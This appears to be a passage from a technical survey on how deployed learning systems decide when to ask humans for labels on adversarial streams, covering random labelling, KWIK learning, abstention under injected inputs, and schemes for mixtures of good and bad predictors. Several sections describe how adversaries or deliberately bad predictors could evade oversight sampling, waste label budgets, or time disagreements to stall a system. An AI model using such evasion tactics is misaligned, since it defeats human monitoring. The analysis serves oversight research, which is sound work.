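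Reserving labels for random selection protects well against a modest flood. If a user adds 1,000 high-scoring messages to the day's 100,000, those messages can take all 500 selected labels but only about 5 of the 500 random ones. A flood that doubles the stream does more harm, because it reduces the bad interactions found through random labels from one a day to one every two days. The rule still holds, since purely random labelling would also find half as many.

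A random share is much better at exposing a repeated pattern than at exposing a single act. With a 50% share, someone who needs only one harmful reply has a 99.5% chance of escaping the random draw. To prevent that reply, the program would have to detect the risk before responding and request help.

### Answering correctly or asking

Some theoretical results hold no matter who chooses the inputs. These include the limit on mistakes for Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' coin-tossing rule, and AURORA's guarantees, which hold for prompts in any order. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter requirement that the program either answer correctly or ask.

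An opponent picks the true rule from a class of rules given to the program, then picks every input. For each input, the program either gives an answer or returns "I don't know". It receives the correct answer only after returning "I don't know", much as an operator sees a label only after a query. A run fails if the program gives a single wrong answer, and the probability of failure must stay below a set level. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay within a limit that holds for every sequence of inputs.

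If the class is finite and the labels contain no noise, the disagreement rule of Cohn and colleagues meets this requirement. Each label the program requests eliminates at least one remaining rule, so it needs at most H − 1 labels for a class of H rules. In an example from the paper, one of a bar's patrons starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the program can learn to predict fights from at most 89 labels, although 1,024 groups could turn up.

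The limit can still be far above the number of labels needed for an ordinary stream. In the refund example with a cutoff somewhere between £40 and £90, there are 5,000 possible cutoffs in whole pence. If claims are spread evenly across the gap, the program needs fewer than 20 labels on average. If the cutoff is £90 and someone submits claims of £40.01, £40.02 and so on, each label rules out only one possible cutoff, so the program needs 4,999 labels, which is almost five days of the label budget.

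Forbidding all mistakes can also greatly increase the number of questions a program must ask. For example, a rule might send a case to a person only if certain conditions from a list of n are all true. A program that is allowed mistakes can learn such a rule by guessing "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a program that must never be wrong may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies programs that may make a limited number of mistakes in order to ask less often.

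Noise increases the number of questions further. If the answers about one repeated input vary like flips of a biased coin, estimating the probability of heads to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) questions. That is 738 questions about a single input when ε and δ are both 0.05. The accuracy guarantee also fails if the true rule isn't in the class, because all the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer.

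Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, drop the requirement that some classifier in the class always gives the right answer. Their program gets a label only when it abstains, which makes this the closest match to paying for each label. They compare it with the classifier in the class that abstains least often while never making a mistake. Over T inputs from an opponent who adapts to the program, it makes at most T^μ mistakes and about T^(1−μ) more abstentions than that classifier, where the operator chooses μ between 0 and 1. For 100,000 inputs, 1,000 extra abstentions correspond to about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method can improve on this dependence on T in the worst case. The total number of labels may be much higher than the number of extra abstentions, because the comparison classifier may itself abstain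 often.

When one mistake can do irreparable harm, even 100 mistakes may be too many. If every interaction carried a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100,000 interactions without a catastrophe would be about 0.005%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a program that can ask a mentor what to do and learns only from the mentor's answers. They prove that, in general, a program that asks on a shrinking share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would have avoided it.

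The result improves if the program knows a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if an action the mentor takes on one input is nearly as safe on similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues show that the program's total extra risk compared with the mentor, and the share of inputs on which it asks the mentor, can then both fall towards zero as the stream grows. A class is learnable if a program could learn it from inputs chosen by an opponent when shown the correct action every time. A richer class is also learnable if the opponent can't concentrate the inputs too tightly.

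### Choosing among models on an adversarial stream

Picking the best of several existing models is easier than training one. Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, analyse model selection for a stream that an opponent fixes in advance. Their method, Model Picker, chooses a model at random for each input, favouring those with the fewest estimated mistakes. The more these favoured models disagree, the more likely it is to request a label, much as in Online LLM Picker.

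With k models and T inputs, its expected number of mistakes exceeds the best model's by at most 2√(2T ln k). For ten models and 100,000 inputs, that is about 1,360 extra mistakes. If at least two models disagree on every input, the expected number of queries is at most

5√(T ln k) + 2L,

where L is the number of mistakes the best model makes. This comes to about 2,400 queries if the best model is perfect and 22,400 if it is wrong on 10% of inputs. The second term grows in proportion to the stream's length if the best model's error rate stays constant. Karimi and colleagues give an example in which all the models are bad and the program really does need that many labels, so a better proof couldn't remove the problem.

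They also cite a limit of √(2T ln k / q) extra mistakes on any stream when querying at random with a fixed probability q. With q at 1%, this is about 6,800 for a day of 100,000 interactions. For thirty days treated as one stream, it is about 37,200, or 1.2% of interactions. Purely random labels can therefore identify a nearly best model even on an adversarial stream, and the number of labels needed is predictable. Model Picker has a tighter limit on mistakes, but an opponent can make it request labels for far more than 1% of interactions.

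Neither limit on extra mistakes protects the operator from mistakes that all the models share. Model Picker, like Online LLM Picker, never queries an input on which all the models agree. Someone can therefore keep harmful cases unlabelled by choosing inputs that every model gets wrong in the same way, though the random queries would find some of them.

### Ordinary inputs mixed with injected ones

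Most streams fall somewhere between entirely random and entirely controlled by an adversary. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models a stream in which ordinary inputs come from one fixed distribution and an adversary can inject any number of others. The program never learns which inputs the adversary injected. For each input, it predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then it sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts against it only if the input was ordinary.

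This scoring lets the program be cautious about strange inputs without abstaining on everything. But the disagreement rule can be too cautious. For example, if a chatbot may fail on one narrow band of refund amounts, the rule abstains on almost every claim. A simpler rule predicts that a claim is safe if its amount lies between two amounts known to be safe. If there is only one band, this rule makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals where the band is.

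*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves a general version of this idea. When the distribution of ordinary inputs is known, each round works as follows.

1. An input arrives. The program measures how much ambiguity would remain among the possible rules if the label were 0, and how much if it were 1. The measure depends on how likely it is that the remaining rules could label a few fresh ordinary inputs in every possible combination.
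2. If both answers would leave more than three-quarters of the present ambiguity, the program abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more ambiguity.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the rules that agreed with it, and the ambiguity falls by at least a quarter.

The ambiguity starts at no more than (1 + T)^d, where d is the VC dimension of the rules, and can't fall below 1. For d = 10 and T = 100,000, it can fall by a quarter only about 400 times, so the program makes at most about 400 mistakes. It also makes at most two needless abstentions on average. The original algorithm of Goel and colleagues had limits of about 1,150 mistakes and 60 needless abstentions.

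#### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

An operator usually doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs and can't reliably learn it from the stream, because an adversary injects an unknown part of the stream. Goel and colleagues gave algorithms for two simple kinds of rule, whose mistakes and needless abstentions together grow roughly as √T. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. It applies when the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues later tightened this guarantee.

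The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except in the first row. The operator chooses α, which sets the balance between the two kinds of error.

| Ordinary distribution | Source | Mistakes | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Goel and colleagues | d² log T | 6d |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | d | 2 |
| Unknown | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3α) | d² T^(1−α) |
| Unknown | Blanchard and colleagues | T^α | d T^(1−α) |

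With d = 10 and 100,000 interactions, the limit from February allows more needless abstentions than there are interactions, whatever α is. Blanchard and colleagues' limit, again ignoring constants, allows about 1,000 of each kind of error when the two are balanced. They also prove that no program can beat this limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Edelman and Goel, also in February, showed that an adversary can force a program that doesn't know the distribution into a total of at least order √T wrong predictions and needless abstentions over T rounds. For 100,000 interactions, √T is about 316. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own kind of input. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary and the rest are injected, but the program can't tell which is which. Until a block's one positive case has appeared, a prediction has roughly a 1 in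 √T chance of being wrong. An abstention has a 1 in √T chance of being needless. Edelman and Goel also give a program whose total grows roughly as T^(2/3) for inputs with two features and a straight boundary between the labels.

An adversary who adapts to the program is harder to handle. Against such an adversary, Blanchard and colleagues' limits for linear classifiers with p features include a factor of p⁵. With ten features, this factor alone is 100,000, as large as the whole stream. These results assume that every label follows one fixed rule. Heinzler corrected inaccuracies in the original argument and extended part of it to noisy labels, for rules with a single cutoff.

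#### Why this doesn't prove that labels are saved

The programs in this model see the correct label after every prediction, which is how the program in the refund example learns about the band. A deployed program that got no labels for its high-confidence predictions would keep making the same mistake. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer processor that predicts which branch of a program to run next and soon receives the correct answer. The processor gets its labels for free, but the operator of a deployed program has to pay a grader for them.

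Both papers with guarantees for every class also cover "censored" feedback, in which the program gets no label when it abstains. But it still gets one after every prediction, so a program that predicts on 99,000 of 100,000 interactions gets 99,000 labels. In stream-based selection, by contrast, the program gets labels only for the interactions it queries.

The disagreement rule is an exception because it needs a label only when the remaining rules disagree. Goel and colleagues note that its abstention rate equals its query rate in stream-based active learning. For a single refund cutoff, it abstains on at most about 23 ordinary claims in 100,000. But the injection model doesn't penalize abstentions on injected claims, while an operator has to pay for those labels too. The limit of 23 therefore doesn't protect against a user who deliberately wastes the budget.

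### Asking when predictors disagree

A model that steers selection is harder to guard against, because its predictions may be bad on purpose. Taylor considers this problem in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, where an operator has several models that predict how a person would answer a question. One is good and the others may be arbitrarily bad, but the operator doesn't know which one is good.

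Christiano proposed searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking a person those questions. Taylor objected that a bad predictor could deliberately disagree on a strange question that is harmful to ask. *Reliable prediction* also warns that active learning may involve asking people "weird" questions, and suggests drawing the questions from a realistic model of what might come up.

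Taylor's scheme uses only questions from the stream.

1. A question arrives, and the program compares the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they disagree significantly, the program asks a person and gives that person's answer as its output. It then updates every predictor's score.
3. If they agree, the program gives their shared answer without asking.

The good predictor keeps scoring well, so any answer shared by all the well-scoring predictors is close to its answer. At worst, a bad predictor agrees with the others until a question where disagreeing benefits it, and it loses score each time the person contradicts it. If each predictor always gives one definite answer and the good one is always right, the program can discard every predictor that makes a mistake. With ten predictors, it needs at most nine questions. Taylor hoped to prove that, in general, the number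 of questions would not grow much faster than the number of predictors.

The method assumes that at least one predictor is good. If all the predictors make the same mistake, they agree, and the program never requests a label. This might happen in an ensemble whose members start from the same pretrained model. Labeling a random share of interactions would test the assumption, because people would check some of the answers on which the predictors agree.

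#### An imitation learner that asks less over time

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) build a learner on a similar idea and prove results about it. The learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, who can take over at any step. The inputs can come from any source and can depend on the learner's earlier actions, and nothing resets after a mistake.

The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the models by probability and keeps every model that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models above it. It then chooses each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

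Suppose the demonstrator is a support worker who either pays a refund or refers the claim to a manager. Three top models give "pay" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, and "refer" probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, so it pays with probability 70%, refers with probability 10% and asks the worker with the remaining 20%. As long as the true model is among the top ones, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the worker would.

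Cohen and colleagues prove that the query probability shrinks towards zero over time, although the learner may never stop asking completely. If p_t is the query probability at step t, the expected total of p_t³ over all steps is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the prior probability of the true model. The true model stays among the top ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. A small α therefore makes the learner safer but allows more questions.

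The learner was tested on a simulated travel agency, where an employee specifies restaurants for three fussy clients and there are about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked about 487 questions per run on average, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on roughly 4% of those. The theoretical limit on the number of questions in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow one at every step.

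The proofs assume that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list, just as Taylor's scheme depends on a good predictor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. The operator also has to choose α well below the true model's prior probability without knowing that probability.

#### Disagreement at a bad moment

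Both methods need a person to answer before the system acts, but the predictors may disagree when nobody is available. An agent halfway through a bank transfer might have to stop after debiting one account but before crediting the other. A bad predictor could time its disagreement for such a moment, since Taylor's scheme lets it control when it disagrees, though not what people ask. Yu and Blanchard mention a conservative default as an alternative to human review, but that works only where a safe default exists.

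Taylor suggests predicting which questions will come up and asking a person about the disputed ones in advance. This brings back some of the risk in Christiano's proposal, because a powerful search could find a question that a bad predictor had designed to be harmful. Taylor would therefore limit the search to a modest number of possible questions and keep it from looking inside the predictors. This only partly solves the problem, because such a weak search can miss the question that later stops the system.
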